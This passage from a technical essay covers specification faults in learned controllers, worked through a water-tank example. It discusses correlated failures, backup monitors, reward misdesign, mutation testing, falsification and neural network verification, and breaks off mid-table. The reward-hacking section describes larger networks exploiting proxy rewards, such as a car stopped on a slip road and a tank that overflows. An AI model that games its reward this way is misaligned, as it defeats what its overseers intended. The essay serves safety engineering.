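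The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

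Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

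Littlewood and colleagues report that majority voting still helped. Systems of three programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were considerably worse than some single programs. The average failure rate for three programs was about 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been about 1 in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

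Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had championed N-version programming, and his former students argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual development process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the task was too small to leave much room for diversity. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Their own study of six programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

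Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the students had also tested their own programs and that the acceptance tests only checked whether a program could enter the experiment. The students' programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study with six programs had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's longer specification left less room for diversity because it prescribed many of the algorithms. Their best evidence was a repetition by a NASA group that included one of the critics. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs, developed much as UCLA recommended, and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

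The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The critics may still be right that a better process reduces the number of shared faults, since neither side ran a controlled comparison of processes. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they studied and did not claim that N-version programming is useless.

The experiment provides little evidence about specification faults, because Knight and Leveson did their best to remove them. An earlier project had exposed ambiguities in the requirements, and they rewrote the document before the students saw it. They attributed none of the shared faults to the rewritten version. If the requirements had still contained a mistake that all 28 programs followed, every output would have agreed and the tests would have recorded a success. The 1,255 coincident failures therefore measure how far programmers share misunderstandings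 of a well-specified task, and mistakes in the specification would add to them.

### Networks trained separately

Separately trained neural networks also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

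These percentages describe answers to written questions, and most language models learn from overlapping text. A controller's error depends on the plant and on what the controller does next, so the percentages do not carry over to the tank, but the reasons for expecting correlation do. Two networks that imitate the same expert learn that expert's mistakes, and if two networks are trained in the same simulator, neither is trained on whatever the simulator leaves out.

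Developers of a learned controller can measure the correlation for their own task by retraining the network many times to estimate θ(x). Littlewood and colleagues thought analysts would hardly ever be able to make this estimate for real software. If ten of the tank's 100 retrained networks stop the same slow fill too late, θ is about 0.1 on that fill. Repeating this estimate over fills drawn from real use gives the mean and variance of θ, and so the chance that two networks trained this way will fail together.

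The estimate can be no more accurate than the test oracle. An oracle that relies on the gauge would put θ at 0 on hot fills, where the true value is 1. The estimate also covers only the population that the networks came from, and a hundred programs written by one language model from one prompt would have the same limitation.

### A simple monitor that can take over

The backup can be simpler than a second full controller. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor tracks the plant while the learned controller runs it, and switches control to an equally simple backup before the plant can leave a safe region. The monitor only has to detect danger early enough for the backup to work, which is usually far easier to specify and check than doing the task well. Bye's proposal to keep a conventional safety system behind a learned controller follows this principle.

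For the tank, the monitor could be a float switch on the wall that closes a second inlet valve when the water reaches it. If the water rises another 5 cm while that valve closes, the switch must sit above 8.0 m, where ordinary cold fills end, and no higher than 8.15 m, because the rim is at 8.2 m. A switch at 8.1 m would work. If the water rose 25 cm instead, no height would work, and the operators would have to fill the tank less or buy a faster valve. Adelard says more generally that monitors have to limit an AI system in a way that keeps it effective as well as safe.

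Littlewood and colleagues ask about monitors, as they do about diverse versions, how likely the defence is to fail when the main software fails. They use the term functional diversity for subsystems that differ as much as possible in their inputs, technology and physical principles, as when an aircraft estimates its altitude with different kinds of instruments. A float switch differs from the tank's network in all of these ways. It responds to the height of the surface, whereas the gauge responds to the weight of water above it.

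Suppose the float switch fails on 1 demand in 100, which is poor for safety equipment, and that temperature does not affect it. (A real float would sit slightly lower in hot water, which is less dense.) Hot fills then cause an overflow with probability 0.0005 × 0.01, or 5 in a million. Now suppose the plant instead installs a second pressure gauge with the same failure rate, which closes the valve at a reading of 8.1 m. On a hot fill, its reading stops rising at 7.86 m, like those of the other gauges, so it never closes the valve.

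| Arrangement | Overflow from hot fills | Overflow from random failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three channels, no monitor | 0.0005 | 0.000003 | 0.000503 |
| With a pressure-based monitor | 0.0005 | 0.00000003 | 0.0005 |
| With a float switch | 0.000005 | 0.00000003 | 0.000005 |

A crude float switch makes the tank 100 times safer, while a pressure monitor of the same quality makes it less than 1% safer. Multiplying 0.0005 by 0.01 is valid for the float switch only because its chance of failing on a hot fill is also 0.01. If steam left deposits that made the switch stick on one hot fill in five, the tank would overflow on 1 fill in 10,000, however well the switch worked in cold water. Engineers should therefore measure the switch's failure rate in hot water.

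A monitor can also do harm by acting when it should not. If the float switch sticks in the raised position, it keeps the inlet closed, and the pump that the tank feeds may run dry and break. A hazard analysis of the monitored system has to cover these unwanted interventions too.

### When the monitor may be perfect

Engineers can sometimes make a monitor so simple that it may contain no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, showed how to use that possibility in a calculation. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B is simple, and p_B is the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is some demand on which it would fail. Either channel alone can make the plant safe. Then

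chance that both channels fail on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B.

The bound holds because the system fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its developers finished it and doesn't depend on which demand arrives. Given the values of p_A and p_B, the two events are therefore independent and their probabilities multiply. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails.

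This result is attractive because it does not depend on the difficulty function. An analyst who multiplies the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels has to account for demands that are hard for both. Here the factor for B is the probability that it contains any fault, which is the same for every demand.

The argument assumes that each channel can make the plant safe on its own. B must also be simple enough for a claim of possible perfection to be credible, which rules out nearly any neural network as channel B but allows one as channel A. "Perfect" must mean that B does what people need on every demand. Finally, the analyst must know p_A and p_B, or hold uncorrelated beliefs about them. Littlewood and Rushby recognise that those beliefs can introduce dependence.

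A shared specification fault breaks the premises about perfection and about beliefs. Suppose an assessor examines the pressure-based monitor, whose developers have proved that its code implements the rule "close the valve if the reading exceeds 8.1 m". The assessor is 99% sure that the monitor is perfect, so she sets p_B to 0.01, multiplies it by 0.0005 for the network, and reports a bound of 5 in a million, the same bound that was justified for the float switch. The monitor is perfect with respect to its specification, but it fails on every hot fill. Judged against the intent, its true p_B is 1, and the tank overflows 100 times as often as the bound allows.

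The assessor's beliefs are also linked. Anyone who learned that the network overflows on hot fills because the gauge reads low would at once doubt a monitor that uses the same kind of gauge. A cautious assessor can allow for this by setting aside a probability C that the two channels share a fault that defeats both. In the worst case such a fault acts on every demand, and the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

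To claim 5 in a million, the assessor would then have to be more than 99.999% sure that the channels share no such fault, and few reviews of a requirement could justify that much confidence. An assessor who knows how often the shared fault would act can add less to the bound. A 10% belief in the hot-fill fault adds only the 1 in 20,000 calculated earlier, though that is still ten times the original bound. But an assessor who has never thought of hot water does not know that frequency and has to assume the worst case.

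## Testing the specification itself

The tank's developers could run a thousand simulated fills with near-boiling water, in a simulator that models the density of hot water correctly, and the network would pass all of them. On every fill, the water would run over the rim, but the gauge would stop rising at 7.86 m, and the test program would record a pass because the reading stayed below 8.0 m.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling a right result from a wrong one. It usually arises because nobody knows the right answer in advance. The tank's developers have a test oracle, but it contains the same mistake as the reward. Any test that checks only the specification will pass harmful behaviour that meets it. Such tests can still expose requirements that contradict each other.

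Finding the other specification faults requires information from outside the specification, such as a person's judgement of a concrete situation or a measurement that does not depend on the suspect instrument. Hazard analyses such as STPA, a method for finding control actions that would be unsafe in some context, can help identify which situations to examine.

### What a reward would accept

Engineers can check a reward before they train anything. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight such checks and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. One check takes two outcomes that everybody ranks the same way and computes the total reward for each. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could estimate both totals, seven scored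 the crash higher. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody.)

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

The two rewards that passed this check needed a finer one. Suppose a car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Write G for the total reward of an outcome. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

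G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

which gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

If the car succeeds more often than this, driving has a higher expected reward than not driving. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for each crash and covers half a trip before the crash. The distance per crash is therefore (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip.

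Isele and colleagues designed one of the two rewards in 2018 for crossing intersections. It subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20 m crossing that takes four seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds. A successful crossing then scores 0.8, a parked car scores −1 and a crash halfway scores −10.1. So p is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83, and the reward favours driving over staying parked even if the car crashes once every 110 m.

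The other reward permits a crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a car could satisfy it while crashing 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. These figures depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, and on summing rewards without discounting later ones, as most of the original projects did in training. But no plausible change to these assumptions would close a gap that large.

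Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A realistic penalty from the start might stop the car from ever learning to drive, because it crashes so often early in training that staying parked scores best. With a gradual increase, the final reward still expresses the acceptable risk.

The tank's reward looks much stricter because it deducts 10,000 points for a reading above 8.0 m and gives only one point per metre. Aiming for 8.0 m instead of stopping safely at 7.6 m gains 0.4 points if it succeeds and loses 10,000 if it overshoots, so the two choices break even at one overshoot in 25,000 fills. An assessor might well accept that rate, but it covers only the overshoots that appear on the gauge.

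The simpler check finds the fault if someone applies it to two hot fills. One that stops at a reading of 7.6 m stays inside the tank and scores 7.6, while one that floods the floor scores 7.86. Nobody at the plant would rank the flood higher. The check takes a minute and needs no simulator, but someone has to think of making this comparison.

### Rewarding the method instead of the result

Knox and colleagues also checked whether rewards contained terms for behaviour thought to lead to good driving, rather than for good driving itself. They found such terms in 13 of 19 publications. One reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Other checks identify outcomes that a reward omits or counts twice.

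All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error, adjusting the terms until the trained car behaved acceptably. This removes faults that appear during the trials, but it can also fit the reward to the trial conditions. For example, a team that adjusted the reward for a tank-filling controller until cold fills looked right would not discover faults that occur only in hot fills.

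Developers still use many rewards of this kind. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists common terms that include penalties for jerky steering and small bonuses for every moment without a collision. A parked car would also collect that bonus, so a developer who adds it should repeat the comparison between driving and staying parked.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of outcomes into a score. A person who knows the task looks at pairs of runs and says which of each pair is better. The engineers then check which run earns the higher total reward. If the reward agrees with the person on P pairs and disagrees on Q, and there are no ties, the trajectory alignment coefficient is

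(P − Q) / (P + Q).

The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Suppose a tank operator ranks three cold fills: one that stops at 8.0 m, one that stops at 7.6 m and one that overflows. The reward agrees with the operator on all three pairs, so the coefficient is 1. It disagrees on the pair of hot fills, so adding that pair lowers the coefficient to (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5.

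A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the coefficient helps people write better rewards. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the total rewards of the runs. Networks trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs, against 20% for the second group. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the benefit could be much smaller or larger than the 43-point difference.

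The 2026 study assumed that the eight given quantities were enough to express the task. A similar assumption would fail for the tank if the reward could use only the final reading and whether it passed 8.0 m. The cold fills require more points for higher readings and the hot fills require fewer, so no weights satisfy both. A coefficient that stays below 1 for all weights is a useful sign that a quantity is missing, but it appears only if the comparisons include a hot pair.

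### Measuring the outcome as training improves

Some rewards look sound until a network becomes good at earning them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by writing a true reward and a flawed proxy for the same task, training networks of increasing size on the proxy, and measuring both rewards. They tested nine proxies across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game.

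In one traffic task, the network drove a car that had to merge onto a motorway. The true reward measured average commuting time across all cars, while the proxy measured average speed. Small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast and raised the average speed. Average commuting time increased because the stopped car never arrived.

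The five cases of reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues cite come from this study. In four of them, the true reward fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size. The kind of mistake seems to matter:

| Mistake in the proxy | Proxies tried | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different set of quantities | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured over too small an area | 1 | 1 |

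Nine hand-made proxies are too few to estimate rates for real projects. But the tank fault, which uses a gauge reading in place of a depth, belongs in the second row.

Pan and colleagues also found that proxy and true reward were usually positively correlated across runs, even where training on the proxy did harm. Only the merging task with average speed had a negative correlation. Developers who find a positive correlation in early tests therefore cannot conclude that the proxy is safe to optimise.

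*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple formula for a misspecified reward in systems that generate content. The learned reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true quality and s is a feature that happened to correlate with quality in the training data. Optimisation raises the sum, so if s is easier to raise than q, quality can fall even though the reward predicted quality well in training.

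The tank could show the same abrupt change. Suppose an early network times its stops badly and learns to leave 20 cm of margin below the limit. It stops at a reading of 7.8 m, so near-boiling water is 8.14 m deep and stays in the tank. A better network needs only 10 cm of margin and aims for 7.9 m. On a hot fill the reading never reaches 7.9 m, so the tank overflows. The average proxy score rises by about 0.1, while the share of hot fills that overflow goes from none to all. A plant that tested the early network thoroughly and then installed the better one would have replaced a safe controller with an unsafe one.

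Developers can use the experiment to check their own reward. They train several networks with different sizes and training times, record the reward and an independent measure of the outcome for each, and investigate any point where the reward improves but the outcome does not. For the tank, the independent measure could be a dipstick or a sensor in the floor drain. The tests must also include the triggering condition, because the dipstick and the gauge agree when the water is cold.

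Pan and colleagues knew the true reward because they wrote it. Developers of real systems can only compare a specification with another attempt to state the same intent, and people can disagree about which attempt is right. In the insulin task, the proxy was a medical measure of risk and the "true" reward was the expected cost to the patient. Larger networks made dangerously low blood sugar less likely, but they used so much insulin that the treatment cost more than the emergency visits it avoided. A doctor might well call that a success, and a patient who pays for the insulin might disagree.

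When nobody can measure the outcome directly, developers could compare a new network's actions with those of an older network that people have checked. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors based on this idea, using a scale on which guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, so none would be a dependable safeguard.

Later work has used outcome measures mainly to choose between rewards. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) counted collisions for simulated cars trained on different rewards. In dense traffic, the best reward led to a collision rate of 38.8%, compared with about 62% for two alternatives. Total reward could not have been used for this comparison, because each reward is calculated differently. Even the best reward is far from a specification of safe driving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward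 Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead addresses reward hacking during training.

### Vacuity, coverage and mutation

Formal properties need their own checks, because a controller can provably satisfy a property that requires nothing useful. A property is vacuous if it holds only because the situation it describes never arises. For example, the rule "whenever the gauge reads 8.0 m, the inlet valve starts to close within one second" is vacuous on a near-boiling fill. The gauge never reads 8.0 m, so the rule holds no matter how long the tank overflows.

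Engineers can detect this by replacing the required response with something impossible, such as "whenever the gauge reads 8.0 m, the valve turns into a pump". If the rule still holds, the original result did not depend on the response. For the tank, they need to repeat the check for each kind of fill, because the altered rule fails on a full cold tank but holds on every hot one. That difference should prompt them to ask why the gauge never reads 8.0 m on hot fills.

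Properties can also be too easy to satisfy for other reasons. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) adapts a language for monitoring machines so that it can specify training tasks. Specifications in the original language could require "up to" a certain number of repetitions of a behaviour. A learner satisfies "up to five" trivially, so the adapted language requires an exact number instead.

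Coverage here measures how much of the controller's behaviour the properties constrain. Engineers measure it by changing the controller and checking whether any property fails. Random changes to a network's weights are hard to interpret, so it makes more sense to substitute simple policies. Suppose they replace the tank's network with a policy that never opens the inlet. The property "the gauge reads 8.0 m or less" still holds, which shows that nothing in the specification requires any water in the tank. Engineers could then discover the missing minimum-level requirement before the pump runs dry.

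Engineers can also mutate the specification. They make a small change to a requirement, judge the recorded test runs against the altered version, and see whether any result changes. If none does, the tests cannot distinguish the two versions, and somebody has to decide which is right. The table shows this method applied to a set of cold fills, each with a recorded dipstick reading.

| Change to the specification | Does any result change? | Question for the engineers |
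|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit from 8.0 m to 7.9 m | Yes, every full tank now fails | None |
| Raise the limit from 8.0 m to 8.1 m | No | Does anything depend on those 10 cm? |
| Replace "gauge reading" with "depth of the water" | No | On which fills would the two differ? |
| Require at least 1 m of water at all times | No, because every test starts half full | What happens if the tank runs empty? |

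An engineer answering the third question will probably think of temperature, because the formula that converts pressure to depth includes density, which depends on temperature. None of the test runs include hot water, so the method can suggest a condition that nobody has tested. But a tool that only changes numbers and comparison signs would never produce the third row. Someone has to give it a list of other quantities to try, and that list depends on what people think might matter. Most changes that go unnoticed will be harmless, so experts may have to review many of them to find a fault.

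### Searching for near-violations

Engineers can also have a computer search for dangerous runs, which is called falsification. They start by writing a property in a language such as signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how measured quantities may behave over time. A formula can require that something always holds, eventually happens, or holds until something else does, each within a time limit. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a delivery robot that has to visit one region and then another in time while avoiding two others.

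The search uses a robustness score, which is positive when the run satisfies the property and negative when the run violates it, because a yes-or-no verdict would give the search no direction. The score for "the reading is at most 8.0 m" at one moment is 8.0 minus the reading. The score for "always" is the lowest score over the run, and the score for "eventually" is the highest. If two requirements must both hold, the combined score is the lower of the two. The score approximates what Lindemann and colleagues call the robustness degree, which is how far a recorded signal could shift before the verdict might change.

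The search then has four steps:

1. The engineers choose what may vary, such as water temperature, flow rate and starting level.
2. The computer simulates a run and calculates its score.
3. An optimiser picks new conditions that it expects to score lower.
4. The computer repeats this until the score turns negative or time runs out.

This method finds learning faults efficiently because it concentrates on conditions where the network barely meets the property. To look for specification faults, experts review the lowest-scoring runs, including those that pass, and judge whether each is acceptable in the real plant.

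For the tank, someone doing that review would look in the wrong place. The table gives the scores of two fills, first under the original property and then under "the water is always at most 8.15 m deep".

| Fill | Highest reading | Score by reading | Greatest depth | Score by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, stopped at the limit | 8.00 m | 0 | 8.00 m | 0.15 |
| Near boiling, overflows | 7.86 m | 0.14 | 8.20 m | −0.05 |

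Judged by the reading, the flood appears the safer of the two. An optimiser that minimises this score therefore moves away from hot water, and the experts receive a list of cold fills. Searching for runs where the two scores disagree most would find the hot fills directly, but it requires a second measure of success and a simulator that includes the effect of temperature on density.

The score also helps in designing margins. If the developers required a score of at least 0.15, calculated from the reading, the network would have to stop at a reading of 7.85 m. Near-boiling water would then be 8.19 m deep, just below the rim. A margin protects against any specification fault smaller than itself, including unidentified ones. Lindemann and colleagues consider a related risk, that a system satisfies its property on average but lacks margin in its worst runs. They compared four neural networks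 for lane keeping in the CARLA simulator, using the worst part of the score's distribution.

Other researchers use the same score to train networks. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner propose a framework in which one formal object defines the task, supplies the reward, sets the order of training and diagnoses the result. This avoids mistakes in translating requirements into rewards, but a mistake in the object itself affects both the reward and the diagnosis. If a tank team used "the reading is at most 8.0 m" for all of these purposes, the reward and the diagnosis would agree perfectly.

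Maximising the average robustness score does not always maximise the chance of meeting the specification. A policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin but occasionally fails can score higher than one that always succeeds narrowly. Developers who train on robustness therefore need to count violations separately.

Recent falsification tools train an opponent by reinforcement learning. *Dynasto* (2026) trains another car to provoke collisions with the driving system under test and rewards it only for failures that the researchers' rules classify as valid. This keeps the results from filling with crashes that no driver could have avoided. But the rules are themselves a specification, and a mistaken rule could discard a real fault as an unfair test.

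*Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests several requirements at once, which is a sensible way to look for conflicts between them. The tester can choose among distance to other vehicles, time to collision, route completion, comfort and speed relative to traffic.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot should not take its reward literally. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there, so the reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations but weak evidence of what they want in others.

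They express this with Bayes' rule. Suppose the intent is a list of weights w on features of a run, such as distance travelled or time spent on grass. Let φ be the average features that a robot produces in the training environment when it follows the written reward. A designer who intends w is more likely to write a reward that does well by w, so

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ).

The number β measures how good the designer is at the job. Turning this around gives the probability of each possible intent:

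P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing it is hard because it requires finding the best behaviour for each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the idea on a simulated robot crossing a map of dirt and grass. The test maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten. A robot that followed the written reward would drive through the lava if that was the shortest way. A robot that inferred which rewards the designer might have intended avoided it. Rewards that punish lava and rewards that ignore it lead to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so the robot considered both possible and planned cautiously where they disagreed. Both robots did worse when they had to sort the terrain into known types first. The robot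 following the written reward could mistake lava for the target, and the inference became harder because it had to work from the sorted terrain instead of the raw observations.

The intent for the tank could be either that the reading must not pass 8.0 m or that the water must not be more than 8.0 m deep. Every cold fill gets the same score under both, so training on cold fills does not change their relative probability. On a near-boiling fill, continuing past a reading of 7.6 m gains at most 0.26 points if the first intent is right and loses 10,000 if the second is. If the developers give the second intent a probability of only 1%, the expected loss from continuing is about 100 points, so a cautious controller with a thermometer stops at 7.6 m. Without a thermometer, the controller cannot detect that a fill is hot, so it would have to stop at 7.6 m every time.

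Developers can use the same reasoning without building such a controller. They list rewards that fit the training runs equally well, find situations where those rewards lead to different actions, and ask the operators what should happen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be important, partly because a robot that relies on caution alone also avoids unfamiliar things that are good.

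The method can only weigh intents that somebody has included. If every candidate reward for the tank uses the gauge reading, the inference returns a confident answer about the wrong quantity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the candidate rewards must include a good approximation to the true one. Their model also treats the designer's mistakes as independent, but trusting the gauge is a single mistake that affects the whole reward.

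*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly treats the true reward as unknown and the written one as an approximation, on the grounds that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. Both works therefore leave designers with uncertainty about the true reward, which they can reduce by asking people more questions.

### Estimating how many faults remain

After these checks, the project team will have a list of faults it has found and corrected, but a safety assessor will want to know how many it missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it by capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see what share of a second catch is marked.

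Two independent reviewers can take the place of the two catches. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 faults in the tank's specification, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B has found half of A's faults. If A's faults are no easier for B to find than any others, B has found about half of all the faults, so there are about 20. In general,

estimated total = (A's faults × B's faults) / faults found by both,

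which here is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two lists contain 16 different faults, so about 4 remain.

The estimate is imprecise when the numbers are this small. With an overlap of 8 instead of 6, the estimated total would be 15 and the reviewers would have found 14, leaving 1 undiscovered. With an overlap of 4, the estimated total would be 30 and they would have found 18, leaving 12. The reviewers must also agree on when two differently worded findings describe the same fault.

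Shared blind spots cause a more serious error. Suppose the specification has 30 faults, and 10 of them depend on the belief that the gauge shows the depth. Both reviewers hold that belief, so neither finds any of the 10. Their lists and overlap are the same as before, so the estimate is still 20, and they would report 4 remaining faults when there are 14.

The algebra is the same as for diverse programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Let a be the chance that reviewer A finds a particular fault and b the chance that reviewer B does. Apart from sampling error,

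estimated total / true total = E[a] × E[b] / E[ab],

where the averages run over all the faults. If the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, E[ab] is larger than E[a] × E[b] and the estimate is too low. In the example the ratio is (12/30) × (10/30) / (6/30), or 2/3.

If the reviewers specialise in different things, the estimate can instead be too high. A chemist and a programmer, for example, might each find faults that the other would miss, so their lists would hardly overlap. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, and the pair will probably also find more faults than two similar reviewers would. But different job titles do not guarantee that two reviewers will find different faults.

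Engineers can also seed faults by adding known ones to a copy of the specification before the review. Suppose they add 10, and the reviewers find 8 of them along with 16 genuine faults. If genuine faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, the reviewers have found 80% of them, so there are again about 20 genuine faults in total. However, people can only seed faults they have thought of. A wrong number in a limit is easy to insert and fairly easy to spot, but nobody who trusts the gauge would seed a fault about the density of hot water. Seeding faults from accidents at other plants would be a fairer test, because people have already missed those faults.

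Even a correct count of faults would not give the tank's probability of failure. A specification with 14 minor omissions may be safer than one with a single fault that acts on 1 fill in 2,000. The estimates are most useful as a warning. If the two lists barely overlap, or the reviewers miss most of the seeds, the review is incomplete. A reassuring result is much weaker evidence, because two reviewers who both trust the gauge would also produce one.

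## What formal verification of a neural controller proves

Formal verification treats the network as a mathematical function and proves a property of it for every input in a stated set, whereas tests and searches cover only the runs that somebody tries. Zhang and Li note that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods for systems at high SILs. But a proof establishes only the property that engineers wrote down.

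The simplest problem is open-loop, meaning that it concerns a single run of the network. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, X a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The verifier has to show that

f(x) is in Y for every x in X,

or find an input for which this is false. For the tank, X could be all gauge readings of 8.0 m or more, and Y the single output "stop filling".

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

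Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a toy network with one input x between 0 and 2:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Suppose engineers need to prove that y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 2. Bound propagation carries ranges through the network one operation at a time. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting gives the range [−1, 2] for y, so the proof fails even though the property is true. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it does not account for both terms containing the same x.

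Branch-and-bound splits the input set into smaller sets and repeats the check on each. A natural split is at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches on. The network reduces to y = x below 1, so y is at most 1 there, and to y = x − (x − 1) = 1 above it. Together, the two cases prove the property. The proof needs these linear expressions as well as the split, because plain intervals would still allow y to reach 2 on the upper half.

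The leading tools keep track of x with linear bounds. ReLU(z) is never below αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, so in the toy network

y ≤ x − α(x − 1).

The proof fails with α = 0, where the bound is 2, but succeeds without any split with α = 1, where the bound is 1. The tools search for good slopes automatically and split only where the best linear bounds are too loose. They have to avoid most splits because each ReLU that may be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases.

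A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the toy network shows. Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks because splitting every ReLU leaves only linear pieces. Random sampling can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

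### What the tools can handle

Researchers compare open-loop verification tools at VNN-COMP, an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on networks with a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The average time limit per problem ranged from 20 seconds to an hour, depending on the set of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

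A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The properties of the 138-million-parameter network concern small changes to one image at a time, whereas a controller's properties usually cover wide ranges of plant states. The winner settled only 38 of 60 deliberately difficult problems with smaller image networks. Results also depend heavily on the tool. Two tools settled all 80 problems in a set about the stability of a small quadrotor drone controller, but no other tool proved any of the true properties.

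### Verifying the network and the plant together

An open-loop property says nothing about what the plant does after the network has acted. Closed-loop verification adds a model of the plant and follows sets of states forward in time:

1. Engineers state the set of conditions in which the plant may start.
2. The verifier computes every action the network could take in that set.
3. It uses the plant model to enclose every state the plant could pass through before the network acts again.
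4. It checks whether any of those states is unsafe, then repeats from the new set.

If no unsafe state appears within a chosen number of steps, the controller is safe for those steps. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, also explain how to guarantee safety indefinitely. If the new set of states lies entirely inside the previous one, the plant can never leave it.

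A computer can rarely represent the exact set of reachable states, so it encloses them in a simpler shape such as a box. The box contains some states that the plant cannot reach, and the next step of the calculation starts from those as well. For example, suppose a simpler tank controller raises the level by half the remaining distance to 8 m every minute. The water is cold and starts between 6 m and 7 m. The table compares the true levels with those from interval arithmetic, which treats the level and the amount added as unrelated.

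| Time | True range of levels | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 to 7 m | 6 to 7 m |
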